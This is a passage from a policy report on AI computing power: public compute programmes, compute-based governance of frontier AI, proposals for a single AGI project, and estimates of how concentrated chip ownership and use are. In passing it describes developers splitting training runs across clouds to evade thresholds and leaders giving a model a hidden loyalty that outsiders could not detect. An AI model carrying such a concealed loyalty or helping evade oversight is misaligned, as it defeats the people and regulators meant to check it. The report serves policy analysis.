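| UK AI Research Resource, 2030 target | 110,000 | Twenty times Isambard-AI |
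| EU gigafactories, all seven at full size | 580,000 or more | 24 times JUPITER |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,740,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate |

For the European row, ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, presumably JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The most natural reading is that four sites must each have three times JUPITER's chip count and three sites must each have four times, for a total of 24 times. Using the same number of newer GB200 chips would raise the total to nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, still less than OpenAI had years earlier.

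Supporters can reply that research does not need frontier scale. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful systems and wants broad access one level down. But she adds that researchers must stay "in shooting distance", or they will have no path from testing an idea to trying it at scale. A few thousand chips shared among hundreds of teams can support a good deal of useful science, but they probably leave researchers too far from the frontier to meet that condition.

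### Where the public money goes

Public programmes mostly buy from, or rely on gifts from, the companies whose power they are meant to offset. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

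Those credits are worth less to the public than the same sum in cash. Amazon's credits can pay only for Amazon's cloud, and researchers who build their work there may find it costly to leave. The White House did not explain how the companies valued their pledges or how long they have to deliver them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

Public ownership answers part of this objection. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has given the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois $334 million for a system called Garnet, which should start in mid-2027 (NCSA, 2026). Nvidia will be paid for the chips, but a public university will run the machine, so no cloud company can withdraw it or raise the price. Public ownership can thus reduce dependence on cloud companies, but it does almost nothing to reduce dependence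 on chip designers. The Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will eventually help European chip designers, but this is much less certain.

A public buyer also doesn't create more memory or packaging in the short run, so some of the chips it buys would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Even in China, where a national computing network begun in 2021 links data centres and supercomputers so that researchers and companies can buy computing much as they buy electricity, Nagar and Eaves see signs that US export controls have caused a shortage of advanced chips. A government can share out the chips it has more fairly or more usefully, but it still depends on others to supply them.

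Public ownership does not guarantee public control either. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities managed shared fisheries and irrigation. In the arrangements that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them. NAIRR's new centre will have a user forum and feedback channels, which fall short of giving people that role in changing the rules. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, wants communities to have "some kind of sense of control" over the technology. California's statute gives unions and public-interest advocates a place in the planning, but dissolves the official consortium once it has delivered its report.

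### A private grid

Anjney Midha, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is trying to widen access to computing power without regulation or public ownership. His company AMP pools capacity from several clouds and supplies it at cost to the startups it invests in, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. AMP owns no chips or data centres itself. It estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the computing power inside independent AI labs sits idle, though as a company that sells pooling it has an interest in that figure. If the estimate is right, pooling could capture some economies of scale without any owners having to merge.

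In October 2026 National Compute, another company that Midha co-founded, presented a plan for a larger "National Compute Grid". Researchers, companies and government agencies could buy computing as they need it, reserve blocks for big projects or connect their own systems. Its supporters include the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe and several universities, and its investors include pension funds. The company aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030 and has allocated 750 megawatts of that so far, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico. The company also planned to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in credits.

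At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, 2 gigawatts would run about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, several hundred times NAIRR's capacity and roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Midha has said there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. If 2,000 companies divided the grid equally, each would get one megawatt, or some 900 H100-equivalents. By sharing, a company could use many times that for a few weeks, which may be enough to test a promising idea but would not let it keep up with a frontier developer for long.

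National Compute's planning document compares the computing grid to the electricity network and the interstate highways. States own most of the interstates, and regulators oversee who can use the electricity network and on what terms. National Compute, by contrast, is a private company with no legal duty to serve anyone, so a small developer it turned down would be no better off than one that Google or Microsoft turned down.

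## The case for using scarce inputs to oversee AI

Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI see a use for the present concentration of chips, which advocates of competition rules and public computing want to reduce. If only a few sites can train the most capable models, a government can watch those sites, set conditions for them and, in an emergency, cut off their chips or power.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of this view. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and disagreed about which controls, if any, would be wise.

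### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Their argument rests on four properties of compute:

- It is detectable. Frontier training needs very large sites, and only about 140 data centres in the relevant size class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict RSA encryption.
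- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Even TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations shows how these properties work together. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves about 30% of the peak. The run then takes

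10²⁶ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.3) ≈ 340 billion chip-seconds,

or about 94 million chip-hours. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need 39 days, and the computing equipment would draw about 145 megawatts throughout. The local utility would know about such a site before it opened, and suppliers would have records of the chips. From the number of chips, a regulator could work out how soon the developer might cross a legal limit.

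Governments usually regulate a product when people sell or use it, but a finished AI model is much harder to find than the computing cluster that trained it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The largest openly released models are about one terabyte in size, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained.

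A government that controls compute could see who is developing what, steer chips towards uses it favours and enforce rules. Some of the methods that Sastry and colleagues discuss are administrative, such as a registry of chips or a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs. Others are speculative, such as chips that could not start a very large run until several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person.

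### What later work added and disputed

Lawmakers first applied the argument by setting thresholds for training compute. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Trump revoked the order, but the EU rule is in force.

Both thresholds count only the compute used in training. Developers can now make a model more capable after training by using more compute to let it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that such methods might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. It also notes that the problem may be limited, because an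 older model given 100,000 times as much compute might be unable to use most of it. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen.

Monitoring how people use models would close part of the gap. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting use, and finds that fifteen can build on technology already in commercial use. None of them is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

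*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the more basic objection that compute may well be a bottleneck for frontier research but is not a good measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Sastry and colleagues had conceded part of this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and the 2023 order set a special threshold at that level for models trained on biological sequences. A regulator can use chip counts to identify which large developers to examine, but somebody still has to examine the models, and small specialised models need other rules.

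How low the limit should be depends on what the government is trying to prevent. The 2023 order covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of one standard Nvidia rack. Sixteen H100s would take more than 600 years to complete the run described above. A limit that low makes sense only if training becomes far more efficient or people learn to pool many small clusters. It would also require inspectors to visit a very large number of ordinary businesses and universities.

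Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that governments could lose this means of control before they decide whether to use it. He recommends tracking existing chips, building tamper-resistant location checks into new ones and keeping chip production concentrated. The location checks need engineering that hardly exists yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that specialists in hardware security rarely work on such uses. Barnett would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them remote access instead. Small developers could then use chips only as customers of the cloud companies whose power antimonopoly advocates want to reduce.

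### The levers a government already holds

The United States has no public licensing of frontier AI, no required testing before release and no legal power to halt a dangerous system, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment on frontier responsibilities. But federal and state governments also play several roles in the supply of chips, power and sites, and each role gives them bargaining power.

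| Role | What it can require | Grounds for refusal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Reports on computing, security standards, access for inspectors | Tenant rejects the lease terms | Builders can use private land |
| Power regulator | Forecasts and records of demand, technical standards, cuts in an emergency | Connection would endanger the grid or breach its rules | Authority covers cost and reliability, not AI models |
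| Reactor licensor | Safety reports, guarded sites, resident inspectors | Reactor is unsafe or insecure | Authority stops at the reactor |
| Export authority | Records of buyers and uses, security at foreign sites, inspections | Sale threatens national security | Little reach over domestic users |
| Customer | Test results, security standards, audit rights | Product fails the contract's terms | Companies can decline to sell |

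As a landlord, the federal government can set almost any terms a tenant will accept, which is how Biden could make model evaluations a condition of federal leases. Power and reactor regulators have more coercive authority but much narrower purposes. If a state regulator refused a grid connection because the customer's next model might help terrorists, a court would probably ask what that had to do with electricity rates or reliability. Without a new statute, these regulators would be more useful as sources of information. Barnett lists power infrastructure, satellite images and suppliers' records among the evidence that could reveal whether someone had moved chips to a hidden site.

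Most proposals for direct oversight rely on cloud companies. Under know-your-customer rules, modelled on those for banks, a company would check the identity of anyone buying a very large amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues calculated that the cloud time for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a rule at that level would not affect students or most startups. They propose that government set the conditions and cloud companies only carry them out, because a company that profits from selling compute has a reason to approve too many customers. Identity checks work less well for everyday use of models, where software sends huge numbers of small requests.

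Refusal also becomes more expensive as companies commit to more capacity. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If a government halted training, the company would still owe about $410 billion. Barnett proposes letting developers keep running existing models that are not dangerous, so that they still earn money from the chips.

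### One project instead of several

If a few developers are easier to oversee than many, a single developer might be easier still. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts that Energy Secretary Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

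These proposals usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They differ in who would be in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control, which might take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Chip makers would sell their most advanced products to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership.

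*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers the most detailed design. It is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that ran early communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founding government would have a switch to shut down all the data centres. A host government could probably disable the switches on its own soil, given time, so this safeguard depends on the other members acting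 quickly.

Supporters expect a single project to be more secure and less hurried. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, and no other Western developer would be racing it. If it also had a long lead over China, it would have time to pause at a dangerous stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a later slowdown would be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

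A merger might add less to that lead than supporters hope. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together were using about 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just under twice what OpenAI used alone. The Intelsat design calls for training runs three or even ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so it would need to use chips from more companies, build much more capacity or devote a larger share of existing compute to training.

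China would also respond, and might centralise its own development or, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns, threaten sabotage. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the net effect on both racing and security is unclear, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a much more valuable target. If the project's managers misjudged a model, there would also be no rival with similar expertise to expose the mistake.

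Most of the security benefit does not require a merger, since a government could impose the same standards on several companies. The independent rivals lost in a merger would be harder to replace. According to its own proposal, an allied partnership would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one and add bureaucracy. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought later proposed dividing control among countries to reduce that risk, but concedes that well-regulated private development might still be better.

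Outside the research literature, the argument is more polarised. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as the latest example of the calls for central management that each major technology prompts.

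### Power in the wrong hands

A government that can deny chips to a reckless developer can also deny them to a political opponent, or keep the best models for itself. The extreme case is a coup. People who seize power normally need many soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. Forethought argues that a single AGI project would make a coup easier, because its leaders could keep the most advanced systems from everyone else. They could also give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group, which few outsiders could detect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become, in effect, a world government.

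Leaving the decisions to companies does not remove the danger of relying heavily on one person's judgement. War on the Rocks compares the heads of frontier developers, who can decide to release a powerful model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. This is a reason to have several independent decision-makers, public or private.

Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails for any government that regulates compute. It should leave consumer hardware alone, which is feasible because data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. It should collect as little private information as it can, since leaks would help a developer's competitors. Its powers should be subject to court review, internal inspection and public reporting. Requiring several parties to approve a large training run would stop one official from acting alone, but it would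 also let any one of them block useful work.

These guardrails suit an inspector much better than a state developer. A regulator that receives reports and can suspend a training run has some power to deny compute, but it has no chips of its own and no powerful model to misuse, while a government project would have both. Forethought asked what would make such a project respect its limits once it had become very powerful, and found no plan that came close to answering this. The concentration of inputs is therefore a much stronger argument for reporting and inspection than for state ownership.

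### When capability needs fewer chips

The approach assumes that dangerous models need large sites. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years at the low rate, a developer could match the model that needed 100,000 H100s for 39 days by using about 3,700 for the same time. At the high rate, less than one chip would be enough. Nobody knows whether either rate will last, but even the low one would put the model within reach of many more organisations.

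Training may also spread out geographically. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend chips over the internet, and no central party has to be in charge. New methods have cut communication between groups of chips by a factor of up to 500. The startup Prime Intellect used them to train a model with 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, which exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

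A developer could use the same methods to evade a threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that no company sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues think the companies could detect this if they shared information about their customers, but work on such checks was moving too slowly. If a run were fully decentralised, there might be nobody a regulator could order to stop it.

They still expect export controls and other compute rules to be useful. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but a developer needs just as many of them. Large companies can also copy these methods, and Prime Intellect's model performed worse than others of its size. Distributed training by one company is less of a problem for regulators because the sites are still large and the company is known.

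Better algorithms make older capabilities cheaper, but Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still appear first at the largest sites as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Regulators would then see each new danger at a few known companies before it spread. But a model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when a better model appears. Oversight of large sites can delay the spread of such models, perhaps by years at the low rate of progress and only months at the high one. Sastry and colleagues accept this and want society to use the time, and the compute it can still govern, to build defences.

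### The Energy Department's conflicting roles

An agency may be a poor overseer if it also has a stake in the industry's success. *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reports that the Department of Energy is leasing land at Portsmouth for an AI campus while running the Genesis Mission, which has selected 278 research projects involving 342 institutions. If the department's inspectors found a serious security fault at Portsmouth, closing the site would delay a project that their own leaders had promoted and might interrupt services that the department's scientists relied on.

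Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics said it put promotion ahead of regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department later took over the promotional work. Trump's May 2025 order, which lets the department approve private reactors on its own land, brings the two roles closer together again.

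Complete separation also has a drawback. People who run large computers probably understand them better than outside officials do, and Barnett wants governments to direct their research laboratories to develop ways of monitoring chips. An independent regulator without enough specialists would also be weak, as the NRC's loss of senior staff suggests. The Energy Department could supply technical advice while another body made the decisions. The Commerce Department is not an obvious choice for that role, since it has to arrange financial support for data centres.

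Barnett also suggests resident inspectors like the NRC's, outside audits and legal protection for employees who report dangers. If the inspectors worked for a separate regulator, they could apply the same rules at Portsmouth as at a private campus, and the Energy Department could not order them to ignore a fault.

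## How concentrated AI computing is

The arguments for competition rules and for overseeing AI through its inputs both assume that a few organisations control most AI computing. The best public estimates support this assumption for ownership. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is less concentrated, as the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

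### From chip sales to owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so the ownership figures are estimated from sales. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI estimates their number by splitting Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models and dividing each model's share by its estimated price. It then compares the result with Nvidia's shipment figures. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

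Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers, but it has regularly told investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how many of those chips each company bought, measured by spending. The average of their 2024 figures gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch AI adjusted these shares for 2025. For example, it raised Meta's to about 13%, because an 11% share would have meant that Meta spent a smaller fraction of its capital budget on Nvidia products in a year when it was spending heavily on AI.

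Big buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers account for a fraction h of sales and get a discount d, each dollar buys them

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as it buys the average customer. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

The remaining chips are easier to assign to owners. Through 2025, Google kept its TPU chips and Amazon kept its Trainium chips, so each company is counted as the owner of its own chips. Huawei's chips are assigned to Chinese companies as a group. CoreWeave's chip count can be worked out from the power capacity it reports. xAI's chips are almost entirely at two sites in Memphis. The rest are counted as "Other", which probably consists mostly of smaller specialist clouds.

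Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly 4 million of them from TPUs. That is a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company holds. The figures below for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rougher. They come from applying the revenue shares to the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold, adding AMD and Trainium chips, and scaling the results up slightly so that the five hyperscalers' combined share reaches 71%.

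| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.4 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Oracle | about 1.1 | 5.5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| All others, including Chinese companies | 4.4 | 22% |

The count uses "owner" loosely, crediting xAI with all of its Colossus 2 site even though outside investors hold part of it. Most chips enter the count when the seller books the revenue, which may be months before anyone switches them on. The totals leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers few compared with Google's and Amazon's.

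### Why the published figures differ

Some published figures are lower. An Epoch AI newsletter post put the hyperscalers' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives "more than 60%". The main cause is probably a bookkeeping error that Epoch AI (2026) found in April 2026. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The five companies' 14.2 million is 68% of the earlier total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million.

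A month earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed volumes. The cut removed roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents. With revisions this large, a change of two or three percentage points in the hyperscalers' share could easily be an artefact of the estimates. The eight-point rise since early 2024 is less likely to be one, especially as the uncorrected figures rose by nearly as much.

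### How much the frontier developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
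| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Capacity of its data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The low ends add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million.

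The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind's models probably use some of that half, because companies buy access to Google's Gemini models through the cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. It concedes that both percentages involve a lot of guesswork.

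Anthropic's figure rests on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, but a total above 1 million H100-equivalents is plausible. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 by itself, and Anthropic rented many more chips from Amazon and Google. Reported spending suggests that the figure may instead be too high. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo implies that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of that gap.

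The five developers' share of world compute depends on how many chips were running. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI, and the developers' 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running. The longer delay would also have left DeepMind and Meta's lab with fewer working chips, lowering the developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% (51% without this adjustment). The finding that they used less than half therefore holds in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

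Google and Meta account for part of the remainder. On the same assumptions, Google used about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for search, advertising and other services outside DeepMind, and Meta used about 0.8 million, mostly to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Smaller developers, companies that run openly released models, and makers of image, robotics and biology models use much of the rest. The estimates do not yet cover any Chinese developer, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) attributes to its researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry.

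### From public to private machines

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to cover about 500 systems that started work between 2019 and early 2025. Each system occupied one campus and reached at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer of its day. Companies' share of the combined performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest was under mixed ownership.

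The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing rises about 1.4-fold each year, or eightfold over six years. This almost exactly matches the rise in the private share from 40% to 80% and the fall in the public share from 60% to 15%. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance.

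The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single large addition can change the shares. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments also publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80%. Correcting for this bias would strengthen the trend toward private ownership, unless secrecy was much worse in 2019. The shares measure who owns the machines, but many public researchers rent time on private ones.

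### Which countries have the compute

Comparing countries is harder because a company in one country may own chips in another. The newest broad estimate by location, also from Pilz and colleagues, is that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the 16-bit computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. In H100-equivalents, which favour chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, the American systems totalled 850,000, compared with 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China's share had apparently reached 40% in early 2022, though Pilz and colleagues suspect that this peak may only reflect which systems they found.

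The American lead looks larger when compute is counted by the owner's nationality. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are American and together owned 78% of world compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5% through official channels. One source covers a small sample of machines by location and the other covers nearly all chips by owner, so the two figures for China, 15% and 5%, don't show a fall in its share. Epoch AI does find that the Chinese share of ownership has declined over time.

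Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Adding them would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Trade records are consistent with some smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. None of these figures include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

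Governments outside the United States have tried to build national computing capacity. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that these governments support. Most of the customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Companies rather than states seem to own most of the computers in these projects too.

### A concentration index by owner and by user

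Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies generally describe a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

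For owners, the seven named companies give

25² + 17² + 12² + 11.5² + 5.5² + 4.25² + 2.75² ≈ 1,250.

If thousands of small owners held the remaining 22%, they would add almost nothing to the index. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so the remainder could add at most about 90, if five companies of that size held it. The index therefore lies between about 1,250 and 1,340. Microsoft's and Amazon's holdings are among the less certain, but moving half a million H100-equivalents from one to the other changes the index by less than 50.

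For users, the shares are fractions of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. It makes sense to count all of Google's own use together, and all of Meta's, since one management decides how much its AI lab gets. Google then used about 14.4% of the total, Meta 11.3%, OpenAI 10.9%, Anthropic 7.4% and SpaceXAI 3.8%, which gives

14.4² + 11.3² + 10.9² + 7.4² + 3.8² ≈ 525.

If no other user was bigger than SpaceXAI, the rest could add up to 200 points. Microsoft and Amazon may well have used more than SpaceXAI for their own products, but even 1.5 million H100-equivalents at one of them would add only about 90 points.

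OpenAI accounts for 28% of the frontier developers' 6.1 million, DeepMind for 26%, Anthropic for 19%, Meta for 16% and SpaceXAI for 10%.

| What is being divided | Index | Number of equal-sized companies with the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, worldwide | 1,250 to 1,340 | 7 or 8 |
| Compute in use, worldwide | 525 to 725 | 14 to 19 |
| Compute in use by five frontier developers | about 2,220 | 4 or 5 |

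AI computing is moderately concentrated by owner, not very concentrated by user, and highly concentrated among frontier developers. The worldwide index is lower by user than by owner because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out so much of what they own. The index for frontier developers is high partly because it includes only five companies, which would score 2,000 even if they had equal shares.

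A government that wanted to oversee AI compute through its owners could reach 78% of it by dealing with seven American companies, compared with about 38% if it dealt with the five frontier developers. For competition policy, the worldwide ownership index may understate concentration. A developer that needs 100,000 linked chips cannot assemble them from dozens of small clouds, and Meta, the fourth-largest owner, had no cloud business in 2025. Such a developer therefore has fewer sellers to choose from than the table of owners suggests.

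### Whether concentration is rising

Concentration rose on both measures during 2025. Google's holding grew from about 1.4 million H100-equivalents to 5 million in one year while the world's stock roughly tripled, so its share rose from about a fifth to a quarter. The compute used by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together grew from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 4.5 million, or from 15% to 23% of all the compute sold by each date. The 2024 figures for users are uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 million.

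The ownership estimates stop at December 2025 and are out of date because the market has grown so much since. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through 2026, sellers would deliver about 33 million H100-equivalents during the year, and chips sold before 2026 would make up less than 40% of the stock by the end of it. To keep their 71% share of the stock, the hyperscalers would need to get 71% of the new chips too.

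Nvidia's sales figures suggest that other buyers are catching up with hyperscale customers. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Their purchases had grown 71% in a year and other customers' purchases 195%, which implies that the hyperscale share fell from 69% to 56%. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, quotes Nvidia's finance chief as expecting other customers to make up roughly half of data-centre sales.

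The fall from 69% may be misleading, because Nvidia has probably changed which companies it calls hyperscale. It had put its five largest cloud customers at only slightly over 50% for the quarter to January 2026. Hyperscale sales also grew faster than the rest between the July and October quarters, and their share rose from 55% to 56%.

Nvidia's sales figures also leave out Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Google no longer keeps all of them, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Broadcom's target of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026 would mean about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic was using from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

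Broadcom has also joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, 20 gigawatts would run 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Depending on the contracts, the developers, the investors or companies set up for the purpose could own this computing, and any of these arrangements would reduce the hyperscalers' share.

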